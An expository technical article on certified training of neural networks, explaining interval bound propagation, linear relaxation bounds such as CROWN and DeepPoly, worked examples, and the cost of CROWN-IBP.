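# Linear Relaxation Methods for Fast Certified Training of Neural Networks

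## Certified training and the interval bound

Certified training is a family of methods for training neural networks whose predictions come with a proof that no change to the input below a stated size can alter them. It grew out of work on adversarial examples, which Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022) define in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* as inputs that lie within a small distance of an ordinary input but that the model classifies differently. In their example, a network labels a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after an attacker adds noise too faint for a person to see.

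Most early defences were heuristic and were soon broken. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, describe an arms race in which attackers broke many of the defences proposed at one major conference before the review period had ended. A proof of robustness holds against every attack within the perturbations it covers, including attacks nobody has yet devised. For a network trained in the ordinary way, attempting the proof takes a lot of computation and usually fails. Certified training therefore puts the proof procedure inside the training loop, so that the network becomes both robust and easy to verify. The procedure that needs the least computation is interval bound propagation (IBP), and according to Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, the best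 methods still rely on it.

### The robustness question

A classifier $f$ takes an input vector $x$ (for an image, its pixel values) and returns one number per class. These numbers are the logits, and the class with the largest logit is the prediction. The threat model fixes what an attacker may do. Here the attacker may change every coordinate of the input at once, each by at most $\epsilon$, the perturbation radius. The allowed inputs fill a box around $x$:

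$$B_\epsilon(x) = \{x' : |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon \text{ for every } i\}$$

This box is the $\ell_\infty$ ball, named after the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which measures a vector by its largest absolute entry. With pixel values scaled between 0 and 1, a radius of 8/255 lets each colour value change by up to eight of its 255 steps. The two datasets that recur in this literature are MNIST (handwritten digits, with radii up to 0.4) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes, mostly with radii of 2/255 and 8/255). Many real attacks fall outside the box. Wong and Kolter mention small image rotations, and manufactured glasses that defeated a face recognition system.

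Let $y$ be the correct class. The margin against another class $j$ is the difference of the two logits,

$$m_j(x') = f_y(x') - f_j(x')$$

and the prediction is safe if every margin stays positive over the whole box. Finding the smallest margin exactly is NP-hard, so verifiers usually settle for a lower bound $\underline{m}_j$ on each one. If all the lower bounds are positive, the example is certifiably robust. If one of them is negative, nothing follows: the network may have a real weakness there, or the bound may simply be loose.

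This gives three error rates. The clean (or standard) error is the share of unmodified test inputs that the network misclassifies. The verified error is the share of test inputs that the verifier does not prove are classified correctly under every allowed perturbation, and certified accuracy is 100% minus the verified error. The error under attack lies between the clean and verified errors. It is usually measured with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps in the direction that raises the loss and moves the point back into the box whenever it leaves. The true worst-case error is at least the PGD error and at most the verified error.

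On MNIST at $\epsilon = 0.1$, Wong and Kolter's ordinary network had a clean error of 1.07%, a PGD error of 81.68% and a verified error of 100%. After certified training, the same architecture had a clean error of 1.80%, a PGD error of 4.11% and a verified error of 5.82%. The true worst-case error of the second network therefore lies between 4.11% and 5.82%.

The verified error depends on both the network and the verifier. A stronger verifier can lower it without changing the network's weights, so a comparison between two training methods can mislead if the verifiers differ.

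### Bounding the worst-case loss from below and from above

Robust training aims at parameters $\theta$ that minimise the expected worst-case loss,

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} L(f_\theta(x'), y) \right]$$

where $L$ is normally the cross-entropy. The inner maximum is as hard to compute as the smallest margin. Adversarial training replaces it with the loss at whatever point PGD happens to find. That point is one member of the box, so its loss is at most the maximum, and the method minimises a lower bound. Pushing down a lower bound does not force the maximum down with it. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, give a small example: an image of an eight for which 200 PGD steps with ten random restarts found no misclassification at $\epsilon = 0.1$, although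 an exhaustive search turned up a perturbed image inside the same box that the network read as a two.

Certified training minimises an upper bound instead, and Wong and Kolter supplied the step that turns bounds on margins into a bound on the loss. Cross-entropy does not change when one adds the same number to all the logits, so one can subtract the correct class's logit from each of them and write the loss in terms of margins alone:

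$$L(f(x'), y) = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{-m_j(x')}\Big)$$

Every term in the sum shrinks as its margin grows. Putting the lower bound $\underline{m}_j$ in place of each margin can therefore only raise the value, whichever $x'$ the attacker picks:

$$\max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} L(f(x'), y) \;\le\; \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{-\underline{m}_j}\Big) = L(-\underline{m}, y)$$

The last expression replaces the logits with the negated lower bounds, using zero for the correct class. The theorem holds for any loss that is monotonic and unchanged when the same constant is added to every logit, and for any valid method of computing the margin bounds. Kaulen and colleagues call the right-hand side the verified loss.

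If the verified loss of a training example is below $\log 2$, about 0.69, the sum is below 1, so every $\underline{m}_j$ is positive and the example is certified robust. Even exact margin bounds would generally overstate the worst-case loss, because the right-hand side of the inequality combines the worst perturbations against each rival class, and the perturbation that is worst against one class need not be worst against another.

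### Interval bound propagation

The remaining problem is to compute $\underline{m}$ fast enough to use at every training step. IBP does this by propagating a lower and an upper bound for each neuron through the network, starting from $x_i - \epsilon$ and $x_i + \epsilon$ at the input.

For an affine layer $z = Wh + b$, which covers both fully connected and convolutional layers, it is convenient to describe the box by its centre $\mu$ (the average of the upper and lower limits) and its radius $r$ (half their difference). Any point in the box is $\mu + \delta$ with $|\delta_j| \le r_j$, and output neuron $i$ then takes the value

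$$\sum_j W_{ij}\mu_j + b_i + \sum_j W_{ij}\delta_j$$

The last sum is largest when each $\delta_j$ has the size $r_j$ and the sign of its weight, which makes it $\sum_j |W_{ij}| r_j$. It is smallest when all the signs flip. So the new box has

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

where $|W|$ is the weight matrix with every entry replaced by its absolute value, and the limits are $\mu' - r'$ and $\mu' + r'$. With inputs centred at 0.5 and 0.2, both of radius 0.1, weights 2 and −3 and no bias, the output has centre 0.4 and radius 0.5, and ranges from −0.1 to 0.9.

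The rectified linear unit (ReLU) returns $\max(0, z)$. Because it never decreases, applying it to the lower and upper limits of an interval gives the limits of the output. For example, the interval from −0.1 to 0.9 becomes the interval from 0 to 0.9. The same rule works for any increasing activation function, such as the sigmoid.

An ordinary forward pass multiplies by $W$ once per layer. IBP multiplies twice, by $W$ for the centres and by $|W|$ for the radii. Working with the upper and lower limits directly would take four multiplications. The other operations in IBP take little compute, so the whole bound needs about as much compute as two forward passes. On a small MNIST network, Gowal and colleagues measured 1.5 seconds per epoch (one pass through the training data) for ordinary training, 3.5 seconds for IBP, and 8.5 seconds for adversarial training with seven PGD steps, which provides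 no guarantee.

Each affine step is exact for the box it receives, because every bound is attained at some point in the box. The bounds become loose because a box treats the neurons in a layer as if they could vary independently, even though they are functions of the same input and tend to move together. For example, suppose a network has a single input $x = 0.5$, two hidden neurons $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, and margin $h_1 - h_2$. For positive inputs the margin equals $x$, so its true minimum within radius $\epsilon$ is $0.5 - \epsilon$. IBP combines the lowest $h_1$ with the highest $h_2$, which no single input produces, and gets $2(0.5 - \epsilon) - (0.5 + \epsilon) = 0.5 - 3\epsilon$. This bound turns negative once $\epsilon$ exceeds $1/6$, although the true margin stays positive up to a radius of 0.5.

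The true radius after two successive affine layers is $|W_2 W_1|\,r$, but IBP computes $|W_2|\,|W_1|\,r$. IBP takes absolute values before multiplying the matrices, so terms of opposite sign cannot cancel, and the resulting overestimate compounds with depth.

Gowal and colleagues tighten the bound on the margin by folding the subtraction of the rival logit from the correct one into the final layer. The margin then has a radius of $|W_y - W_j|\,r$, where $W_y$ and $W_j$ are the correct and rival logits' rows of the final weight matrix. This is never larger than $(|W_y| + |W_j|)\,r$, the radius obtained by separately bounding the correct logit from below and the rival logit from above. In their ablation, folding in the subtraction brought a small but consistent improvement, mostly for networks of limited capacity.

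### The growing radius and the mixed loss

*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) notes that Mirman and colleagues had already trained with the same bound, under the name of the box domain. Besides the treatment of the last layer and the use of cross-entropy, Gowal and colleagues mainly added a schedule. The conference version of their work, *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019), warns that using IBP blindly leads to a difficult optimisation problem and unstable performance. This happens because the boxes in an untrained network are so wide at the target radius that the verified loss carries little information about the data.

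Their remedy is to start training at $\epsilon = 0$, where the boxes are single points and the verified loss equals the ordinary loss, and then raise the radius slowly to its target in a ramp-up phase. The network first learns to classify, then gradually adjusts its weights so that the interval bounds stay tight as the boxes grow. In the ablation, the radius schedule proved necessary. The final training radius may also exceed the test radius. The best MNIST results at test radii of 0.2 and 0.3 both came from networks trained at 0.4.

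The second schedule concerns a weight $\kappa$ that mixes the clean and the verified loss:

$$\kappa\, L(f(x), y) + (1 - \kappa)\, L(-\underline{m}, y)$$

Gowal and colleagues began with $\kappa = 1$, which uses only the clean loss, and gradually lowered it to 1/2. A higher final value favours clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues later also tried ending at 0 and keeping $\kappa = 0$ throughout, which puts all the weight on the verified loss and makes training less stable.

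The results were better than one would expect from such a loose bound. The table gives the errors Gowal and colleagues report on MNIST at a test radius of 0.3.

| Training | Clean error | PGD error | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.65% | 99.63% | no useful bound |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 0.70% | 3.73% | no useful bound |
| Linear relaxation (Wong and colleagues' method) | 13.52% | 26.16% | 26.92% |
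| IBP | 1.66% | 6.12% | 8.05% |

Adversarial training has the lowest PGD error in the table and may well have produced the most robust network. These numbers are not enough to confirm that, because the verifier could not prove an error bound below the trivial 100% in the time allowed.

The verified errors here come from a mixed-integer programming (MIP) solver, which searches exhaustively in the worst case. It had ten minutes per image and fell back on a weaker relaxation when time ran out. IBP alone gave 8.21% on the same IBP-trained network, within 0.2 percentage points of the solver's result, so training had made the network's interval bounds nearly tight. The gap was larger on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where IBP gave 55.88% and the solver gave 49.98%. This was also the only setting where IBP training did worse than linear relaxation training, for which the best published figure was 46.11%.

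Gowal and colleagues reported a verified error of 67.96% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, down from an earlier 78.22%. After writing to them, Zhang and colleagues reported that this result had required an additional PGD loss during training, and that without that loss the verified error was 72.91% by the solver and 73.52% by IBP. This makes the improvement over 78.22% about half as large.

IBP also needed little enough compute to try on ImageNet, scaled down to 64 × 64 pixels with all 1,000 classes. At a radius of 1/255, the verified error was 93.87%, compared with 99.9% for random guessing. The clean error rose from 48.84% to 84.04%, a very large increase for so small a radius.

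### The choice in 2019

The main alternative was training with linear relaxations, which enclose each nonlinear operation between linear functions and so keep some of the dependence that a box loses. This training was much slower. Wong and Kolter's procedure must bound every hidden neuron before it can bound the output, which takes an extra pass for each ReLU whose input range contains zero. Their small MNIST network took about five hours to train for 100 epochs on one graphics card, which they estimated was two to three orders of magnitude longer than ordinary training. A later version with random projections was faster, but in Gowal and colleagues' timing it still took two minutes per epoch, some 80 times the ordinary 1.5 seconds, and they could not get it to run on their largest network, which had 230,000 hidden units. Zhang and colleagues describe a slowdown by a factor of hundreds, depending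 on the architecture.

IBP was faster and, at large radii, gave better verified errors, but it was hard to use. Zhang and colleagues found that training on the pure IBP loss frequently diverged because the bounds are loosest early in training, when a meaningful training signal matters most. They also compared the two losses across 18 MNIST and 17 CIFAR-10 architectures with ramp-ups of different lengths. With a short ramp-up and $\kappa = 0$, IBP did not converge reliably on all of them. They attributed this to the loose early bounds and proposed using tighter ones in that phase.

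## How linear relaxation bounds a network

Linear relaxation keeps track of how neurons depend on a shared input, which interval bounds ignore. It bounds each neuron between two linear functions, rewrites these functions in terms of the network's input, and only then computes numerical bounds. In the one-input example with hidden neurons $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, IBP gave the margin a lower bound of $0.5 - 3\epsilon$. When $\epsilon$ is below 0.5, both ReLUs receive only positive values and leave them unchanged, so the margin is $2x - x = x$. Linear relaxation then gives the true minimum, $0.5 - \epsilon$. The method introduces error only at ReLUs whose input can be either positive or negative.

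### Relaxing a single ReLU

Let $z$ be the input of a ReLU, and let $l$ and $u$ be numbers such that $l \le z \le u$ for every allowed perturbation. These are the neuron's intermediate bounds. If $l \ge 0$, the output equals $z$, and if $u \le 0$, the output is zero. The ReLU is stable in both cases, and the method uses the exact linear function. If $l < 0 < u$, the ReLU is unstable and no single line matches it over the whole range. The method then places one line below it and one above:

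$$\alpha z \;\le\; \max(0, z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z - l), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

The upper line is the chord joining the ends of the ReLU's graph over the range, so it equals 0 at $z = l$ and $u$ at $z = u$. The ReLU is convex, so its graph never rises above the chord between those points. Any other valid upper line must be at least as high at both ends, so the chord is the tightest. The lower line passes through the origin. It never rises above the ReLU for positive $z$ because $\alpha \le 1$, or for negative $z$ because $\alpha \ge 0$. The relaxation has not changed since 2018, and Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) state it in the same form in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*.

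The two extreme lower lines, $0$ and $z$, form a triangle with the chord. This triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph, so using both lower lines would give a tighter relaxation than using one. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) explain in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* that their verifier, DeepPoly, keeps only one because with two, the number of constraints could grow very quickly as the analysis moves through the layers. A linear programming solver can use the whole triangle but takes far longer.

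### Backward substitution and concretisation

Write the layers as $z^{(k)} = W^{(k)} h^{(k-1)} + b^{(k)}$ and $h^{(k)} = \mathrm{ReLU}(z^{(k)})$, with $h^{(0)} = x$. Folding the subtraction of the rival logit into the last layer makes the margin a linear function of the last hidden layer, $m = w^\top h^{(L-1)} + b$. Backward substitution rewrites this expression one layer at a time. Suppose it has reached layer $k$ and has established that

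$$m \;\ge\; \sum_i c_i h_i + d$$

Each $h_i$ must now give way to a linear function of $z_i$ without making the right-hand side larger. The sign of $c_i$ determines which line is safe. If the coefficient is positive, a smaller $h_i$ lowers the sum, so the lower line goes in. If it is negative, a larger $h_i$ lowers the sum, so the upper line goes in. For an unstable neuron, with $s_i = u_i/(u_i - l_i)$ for the slope of the chord,

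$$c_i h_i \;\ge\; \begin{cases} c_i\,\alpha_i\, z_i & \text{if } c_i \ge 0 \\ c_i\, s_i\,(z_i - l_i) & \text{if } c_i < 0 \end{cases}$$

The bound is now linear in $z^{(k)}$, and the affine layer lets one replace $z^{(k)}$ by $W^{(k)}h^{(k-1)} + b^{(k)}$ exactly. The new coefficients are $c^\top D W^{(k)}$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix holding the slope used for each neuron (1 or 0 for the stable ones). The constant $d$ collects the bias terms and the offsets $-c_i s_i l_i$ from the chords. Repeating the two replacements down to the input gives a bound $m \ge a^\top x' + d$ for every $x'$ in the box. Zhang and colleagues write its coefficients as a single product:

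$$a^\top = w^\top D^{(L-1)} W^{(L-1)} \cdots D^{(1)} W^{(1)}$$

The gradient of a ReLU network has the same form, with each diagonal entry equal to 1 if the neuron is active at that input and 0 otherwise. One backward substitution therefore takes about as long as an ordinary gradient pass, as Li and colleagues point out.

The same procedure with the two lines exchanged gives an upper bound on an output. LeCates and Wu (2026) note in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* that the lower slope $\alpha$ also enters the upper bound, wherever a neuron's coefficient is negative.

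The last step, concretisation, turns the linear function into a number by taking its worst value over the allowed inputs. In the $\ell_\infty$ box, the worst perturbation moves every coordinate by $\epsilon$ against the sign of its coefficient, which costs $\epsilon|a_i|$ per coordinate:

$$\underline{m} = a^\top x + d - \epsilon \|a\|_1$$

For a perturbation limited in another norm $\ell_p$, the formula uses the dual norm $\|a\|_q$, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$. For example, a perturbation of Euclidean length at most $\epsilon$ can lower the bound by up to $\epsilon$ times the Euclidean length of $a$. Unlike IBP, linear relaxation takes absolute values only after multiplying the matrices together, so two affine layers in a row cause no looseness.

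### Choosing the lower slope

The methods of 2018 and 2019 differ mainly in $\alpha$. One way to choose it is to minimise the area between the two lines over the neuron's range, which is

$$A(\alpha) = \tfrac{1}{2}(u - l)\,\big(u - \alpha(u + l)\big)$$

This is linear in $\alpha$, so the minimum is at one of the extremes: slope 1 if $u > |l|$ and slope 0 if $u < |l|$. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced this rule under the name CROWN, and DeepPoly also uses it. For example, a neuron with inputs between −0.1 and 2 is active over almost all of that range. A lower line with slope 1 is never more than 0.1 below the ReLU, while one with slope 0 could be as much as 2 below it and would no longer depend on the input.

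Several earlier methods instead make the lower line parallel to the chord, with $\alpha = u/(u-l)$. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) does this in its Fast-Lin algorithm to save computation. With equal slopes, the diagonal matrices no longer depend on the signs of the coefficients. The upper and lower bounds on an output then share the vector $a$ and differ only in their constants, so one matrix product can be used for both.

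Wong and Kolter derived the same bounds using linear programming duality. They consider the set of all final-layer outputs that an allowed perturbation can produce, which they call the adversarial polytope, and enclose it in a larger convex set. Minimising the margin over this larger set is a linear program. Any feasible solution of the dual program gives a valid lower bound, so they choose one with a closed form instead of running a solver. Weng and colleagues noticed that, for one choice of the dual variables, this yields the same layer-by-layer procedure as Fast-Lin.

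A third derivation uses zonotopes. In DeepZ, which Singh, Gehr and colleagues presented in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018), each neuron is a linear expression in noise symbols that range between −1 and 1. Shared symbols preserve dependencies between neurons. An unstable ReLU adds one new symbol, and its relaxation is a parallelogram whose upper and lower bounds have the same slope. The parallelogram's area is smallest, at $|l|u$, when this slope equals that of the chord. The CROWN rule gives a smaller area except when $u = |l|$, where the two are equal. On a fully connected MNIST network with 610 hidden units, DeepZ matched Fast-Lin's precision and ran up to 2.5 times faster.

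Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, brought the direct and dual derivations into a common framework. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, use it to sort the methods by the relaxation they apply to an unstable ReLU:

| Methods | Lower line | Upper line |
|---|---|---|
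| Fast-Lin, DeepZ, convex adversarial polytope (Wong and Kolter), Neurify | parallel to the chord | chord |
| CROWN, DeepPoly | slope 0 or 1, chosen per neuron | chord |
| IBP | constant 0 | constant $u$ |

The table includes IBP only for comparison, since IBP immediately replaces each neuron with numerical bounds and never substitutes backwards. The equivalences hold only in exact arithmetic. DeepZ and DeepPoly account for floating-point rounding, but Fast-Lin does not. LeCates and Wu say that the guarantees of current leading verifiers, including their own, hold only up to rounding error.

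The choice of slope affects the largest radius that a method can certify. Because the relaxations change with $\epsilon$, this radius is found by binary search. On an MNIST network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, Zhang, Weng and colleagues certified an average $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.00823 with Fast-Lin and 0.00997 with CROWN, a gain of 21%. The gain was 26% on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network. CROWN took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long as Fast-Lin on these networks, depending on the network and the norm.

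These gains are small compared with the remaining gap between certified radii and successful attacks. On the same MNIST network, the attacks run by Weng and colleagues needed an average perturbation of 0.1303 to succeed, thirteen times the radius that CROWN certified. The true limit lies between the two figures. For a toy two-layer network with 20 neurons per layer, they computed the limit exactly as 0.0777, while Fast-Lin certified 0.0309 and a linear program with the full triangle certified 0.0319. Giving up one side of the triangle therefore reduced the certified radius by only 3% here, although the reduction was about a third for Euclidean perturbations. Most of the $\ell_\infty$ gap remained even with the full triangle, because the linear program still relaxes each ReLU separately.

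CROWN also handles smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, which Fast-Lin does not. The sigmoid is convex for negative inputs and concave for positive ones. If a neuron's range is entirely positive, the chord lies below the curve and any tangent lies above it. If the range is entirely negative, the chord lies above and any tangent below. If the range contains zero, each bounding line meets the curve at one end of the range and is tangent to it on the other side of zero, at a point that CROWN finds by binary search. Backward substitution and concretisation are the same as for ReLU networks, though Zhang, Weng and colleagues measured about 20% more computation with smooth activations.

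### Two neurons worked through

Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ each range over $[-1, 1]$, and let

$$z_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad z_2 = x_1 - x_2, \qquad y = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)$$

These two neurons come from the start of the running example in the DeepPoly paper by Singh and colleagues. The sum $y$ equals $0$, $z_1$, $z_2$ or $z_1 + z_2 = 2x_1$, depending on which neurons are active. It is never negative and never exceeds 2, so its exact range is $[0, 2]$.

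IBP bounds $z_1$ and $z_2$ each within $[-2, 2]$, their ReLUs within $[0, 2]$, and the sum within $[0, 4]$. The sum can't reach 4, because both neurons would have to be at their maximum together, which would require $x_2$ to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

Linear relaxation starts from the same ranges, $l = -2$ and $u = 2$, so both neurons are unstable and each chord is $\tfrac{1}{2}z + 1$. Both ReLUs have coefficient +1 in $y$. The upper bound therefore uses both chords:

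$$y \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}z_1 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}z_2 + 1 \;=\; x_1 + 2 \;\le\; 3$$

The $x_2$ terms cancel, which is exactly the dependence that IBP missed. The lower bound uses both lower lines. With the same slope $\alpha$ for each,

$$y \;\ge\; \alpha z_1 + \alpha z_2 \;=\; 2\alpha x_1 \;\ge\; -2\alpha$$

This is 0 for slope 0, −1 for the parallel slope of 1/2, and −2 for slope 1.

The sign rule comes into play if one subtracts the neurons instead, $v = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)$. The lower bound on $v$ needs the lower line of the first neuron and the chord of the second. With slope 1 this gives

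$$v \;\ge\; z_1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}z_2 + 1\right) \;=\; \tfrac{1}{2}x_1 + \tfrac{3}{2}x_2 - 1 \;\ge\; -3$$

and the upper bound is 3 by symmetry. Any common slope from 0 to 1/2 gives the exact range, and the bounds loosen as the slope rises above 1/2.

| Bound | Range of the sum $y$ | Range of the difference $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | [0, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| IBP | [0, 4] | [−2, 2] |
| Linear, slope 0 | [0, 3] | [−2, 2] |
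| Linear, parallel (slope 1/2) | [−1, 3] | [−2, 2] |
| Linear, slope 1 | [−2, 3] | [−3, 3] |

A linear bound can thus be tighter than IBP on one side and looser on the other. With slope 1, the upper limit of $y$ improves from 4 to 3, but the lower limit falls from 0 to −2, even though a sum of ReLUs cannot be negative. This happens because the lower line $z$ is negative wherever the input is negative, so the relaxation allows negative ReLU outputs. Both pairs of bounds are valid, so one can keep the tighter limit on each side, which here gives $[0, 3]$.

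Setting every slope to 0 would prevent this loss. Both lines then stay between 0 and $u$ over the neuron's range, and the bounds are never looser than IBP's. But the lower line is then a poor fit for neurons that are active over almost all of their range, such as the one with inputs between −0.1 and 2.

CROWN and DeepPoly differ only when $u = |l|$, as in this example, where all slopes give the same area. CROWN's rule then selects slope 1 and DeepPoly's selects slope 0, so two methods that the literature calls equivalent return $[-2, 3]$ and $[0, 3]$ for the same sum. Exact ties should be rare in a trained network, but when $u$ is only slightly larger than $|l|$, both methods use slope 1 and can give looser bounds than IBP in the same way. The area rule sets each neuron's slope separately, regardless of how the rest of the network uses that neuron's output, which is why later verifiers treat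 the slopes as parameters to optimise.

### Bounds for the hidden layers

This requires the intermediate bounds $l$ and $u$. They are easy to compute for the first hidden layer, because its inputs are linear functions of $x$ and concretisation gives their exact range. For the second hidden layer, full CROWN treats each neuron's input as a network output and substitutes backwards through the first layer. The resulting bounds determine which ReLUs in the second layer are unstable and which lines bound them. The third layer then requires substitution through the second and first, and so on up to the output, so every hidden layer after the first needs its own backward pass to the input.

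The running example in the DeepPoly paper has a second hidden layer, which shows how an error in one layer's bounds carries over to the next. The sum $y$ and the difference $v$ each pass through another ReLU, and the network has two outputs:

$$o_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(y) + \mathrm{ReLU}(v) + 1, \qquad o_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(v)$$

The task is to prove that $o_1$ always exceeds $o_2$. DeepPoly's separate bounds on the outputs, $o_1 \ge 1$ and $o_2 \le 2$, are too loose to prove this because they overlap. Bounding the margin $o_1 - o_2$ directly works because the shared term cancels, leaving $\mathrm{ReLU}(y) + 1$, which is always positive.

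With slope 0 in the first layer, the backward pass for the second layer gives $y$ the range $[0, 3]$. Its ReLU is stable, the margin is $y + 1$, and the lower bound of 1 completes the proof. With slope 1, the range is $[-2, 3]$ and the ReLU counts as unstable, although $y$ is never really negative. Its upper limit is larger in size than its lower one, so it too gets slope 1. The margin's lower bound becomes

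$$y + 1 \;\ge\; 2x_1 + 1 \;\ge\; -1$$

and the proof fails. IBP succeeds here, because it never lets $\mathrm{ReLU}(y)$ fall below zero. The parallel slope also succeeds, but only just: it puts $y$ in $[-1, 3]$, gives the second-layer ReLU a lower slope of 3/4, and arrives at a margin of at least 1/4.

Tighter intermediate bounds make more ReLUs stable, so those ReLUs need no relaxation, and bring the bounding lines closer together for the ReLUs that remain unstable. Li and colleagues describe repeated backward substitution as the simplest and tightest way to obtain these intermediate bounds.

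Bounding the hidden layers also takes most of the computation. The final pass starts from one row of coefficients per rival class, which is nine rows for MNIST or CIFAR-10. A pass for a hidden layer starts from an identity matrix with one row per neuron, which can mean thousands of rows, and it must propagate every row back through all the earlier layers. For $m$ layers of $n$ neurons each, Zhang, Weng and colleagues give the total time as order $m^2n^3$.

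An implementation can avoid some of this work. Luna, the verifier that LeCates and Wu describe, runs IBP first and uses the result to find the stable neurons. It then skips the backward pass for any layer with no unstable neurons, and for the first layer, where the interval bounds are already exact. This may save little work early in certified training, because loose interval bounds leave many neurons unstable. Each update also changes the weights, so training must recompute the intermediate bounds for every batch.

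## CROWN-IBP: interval bounds inside the network, a linear bound at its output

CROWN-IBP, which Zhang and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2020, avoids CROWN's slow passes for the hidden layers. It takes the intermediate bounds from IBP and uses CROWN only for the margins. The hidden layers get looser bounds, but the margins still benefit from backward substitution through the whole network. CROWN-IBP is also the name of a training method that starts with this bound and usually ends with the plain IBP bound.

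### One pass forward, one pass back

The forward pass is ordinary IBP. It stores the limits $l$ and $u$ for the input of every ReLU and ends with an IBP lower bound on each margin. The stored limits then determine each ReLU's relaxation, as in CROWN.

The backward pass starts at the last layer with one row of coefficients, $W_y - W_j$, for each rival class. It substitutes backwards to the input as CROWN does, and concretisation then gives another lower bound on each margin. Training needs only lower bounds on the margins, so the method skips the upper ones.

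The bound is valid because lines that enclose a ReLU over too wide a range also enclose it over the true range, though less tightly than lines drawn for the true range would.

The two neurons from the previous section show how much each method loses. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ range over $[-1, 1]$, let $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, and suppose the margin is

$$m = 2.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(y - 1)$$

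The exact range of $y$ is $[0, 2]$, so the smallest possible margin is 1.5. IBP puts $y$ in $[0, 4]$ and $y - 1$ in $[-1, 3]$, which gives only $m \ge -0.5$ and so doesn't prove that the margin is positive.

CROWN-IBP keeps $[-1, 3]$ as the intermediate bounds. The ReLU has coefficient −1 in the margin, so the chord goes in, and over this range the chord equals $\tfrac{3}{4}y$. The two neurons inside $y$ then also have negative coefficients, and their chords add up to $x_1 + 2$:

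$$m \;\ge\; 2.5 - \tfrac{3}{4}y \;\ge\; 2.5 - \tfrac{3}{4}(x_1 + 2) \;\ge\; 0.25$$

This proves that the prediction is safe. Full CROWN would first run a separate backward pass for $y$, which gives an upper bound of 3. With slope 0 for the lower lines, the range of $y - 1$ shrinks to $[-1, 2]$, the chord becomes $\tfrac{2}{3}y$, and the margin bound rises to 0.5. In this example, CROWN-IBP achieves three quarters of full CROWN's improvement over IBP without the extra pass.

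### What the two passes cost

In a fully connected network with $L$ weight layers, $n$ neurons in the input and in each hidden layer, and $n_L$ classes, an ordinary forward pass takes about $Ln^2$ multiplications per example, because each layer multiplies a vector by an $n \times n$ matrix.

The backward pass of CROWN-IBP carries $n_L$ rows through $L - 1$ matrices and needs $(L-1)\,n_L n^2$ multiplications, or about $n_L$ forward passes. IBP adds two more. (The correct class needs no row, so the exact number of rows is $n_L - 1$.)

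Full CROWN adds the passes for the hidden layers. The pass for a hidden layer with $l$ other hidden layers below it starts from $n$ rows and carries them through $l$ weight matrices, at $n^2$ multiplications per row and matrix. Counting these products and the final pass gives

$$\sum_{l=1}^{L-2} l\,n^3 + (L-1)\,n_L n^2 \;=\; O\big(L^2n^3 + L\,n_L n^2\big) \;=\; O\big(Ln^2\,(Ln + n_L)\big)$$

A forward pass takes $Ln^2$ operations. Full CROWN takes $Ln + n_L$ times as many, while CROWN-IBP takes $n_L$ times as many. With $L = 7$, $n = 1000$ and $n_L = 10$, these factors are 7,010 and 10.

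These figures are orders of magnitude because the derivation drops constants. The sum itself is $15n^3$ for seven layers, so full CROWN takes about 2,150 times as much computation as a forward pass, or about 4,300 times if the upper and lower bounds on hidden neurons need separate passes. Full CROWN still takes several hundred times as much computation as CROWN-IBP, and the ratio grows with depth because doubling the number of layers doubles the work for CROWN-IBP and roughly quadruples it for full CROWN.

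Memory use follows the same pattern. For a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, CROWN-IBP stores 10,000 coefficients per example, compared with a million for full CROWN.

Full CROWN is also hard to run efficiently on convolutional layers. A convolution applies one small kernel at every position of an image, and two convolutions in a row are equivalent to one convolution with a larger kernel. Backward substitution, however, puts a diagonal matrix $D$ of ReLU slopes between them. The slopes differ from position to position, so the product $W^{(k)} D\, W^{(k-1)}$ no longer has a single shared kernel. Zhang and colleagues point out that GPUs have no efficient operation for forming this product from the two kernels. Implementations at the time either unfolded a kernel into a full matrix or used sparse matrices, and both methods were slow.

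CROWN-IBP avoids the problem by starting from the output, where the last layer is small and fully connected. Each row of coefficients has one entry per neuron in the layer below, so it can be arranged in the same shape as that layer's image. Multiplying by $D$ rescales the entries. Multiplying by the convolution's weight matrix is then a transposed convolution, which backpropagation uses to send gradients through a convolutional layer. The whole backward pass therefore uses operations that deep learning software already runs fast.

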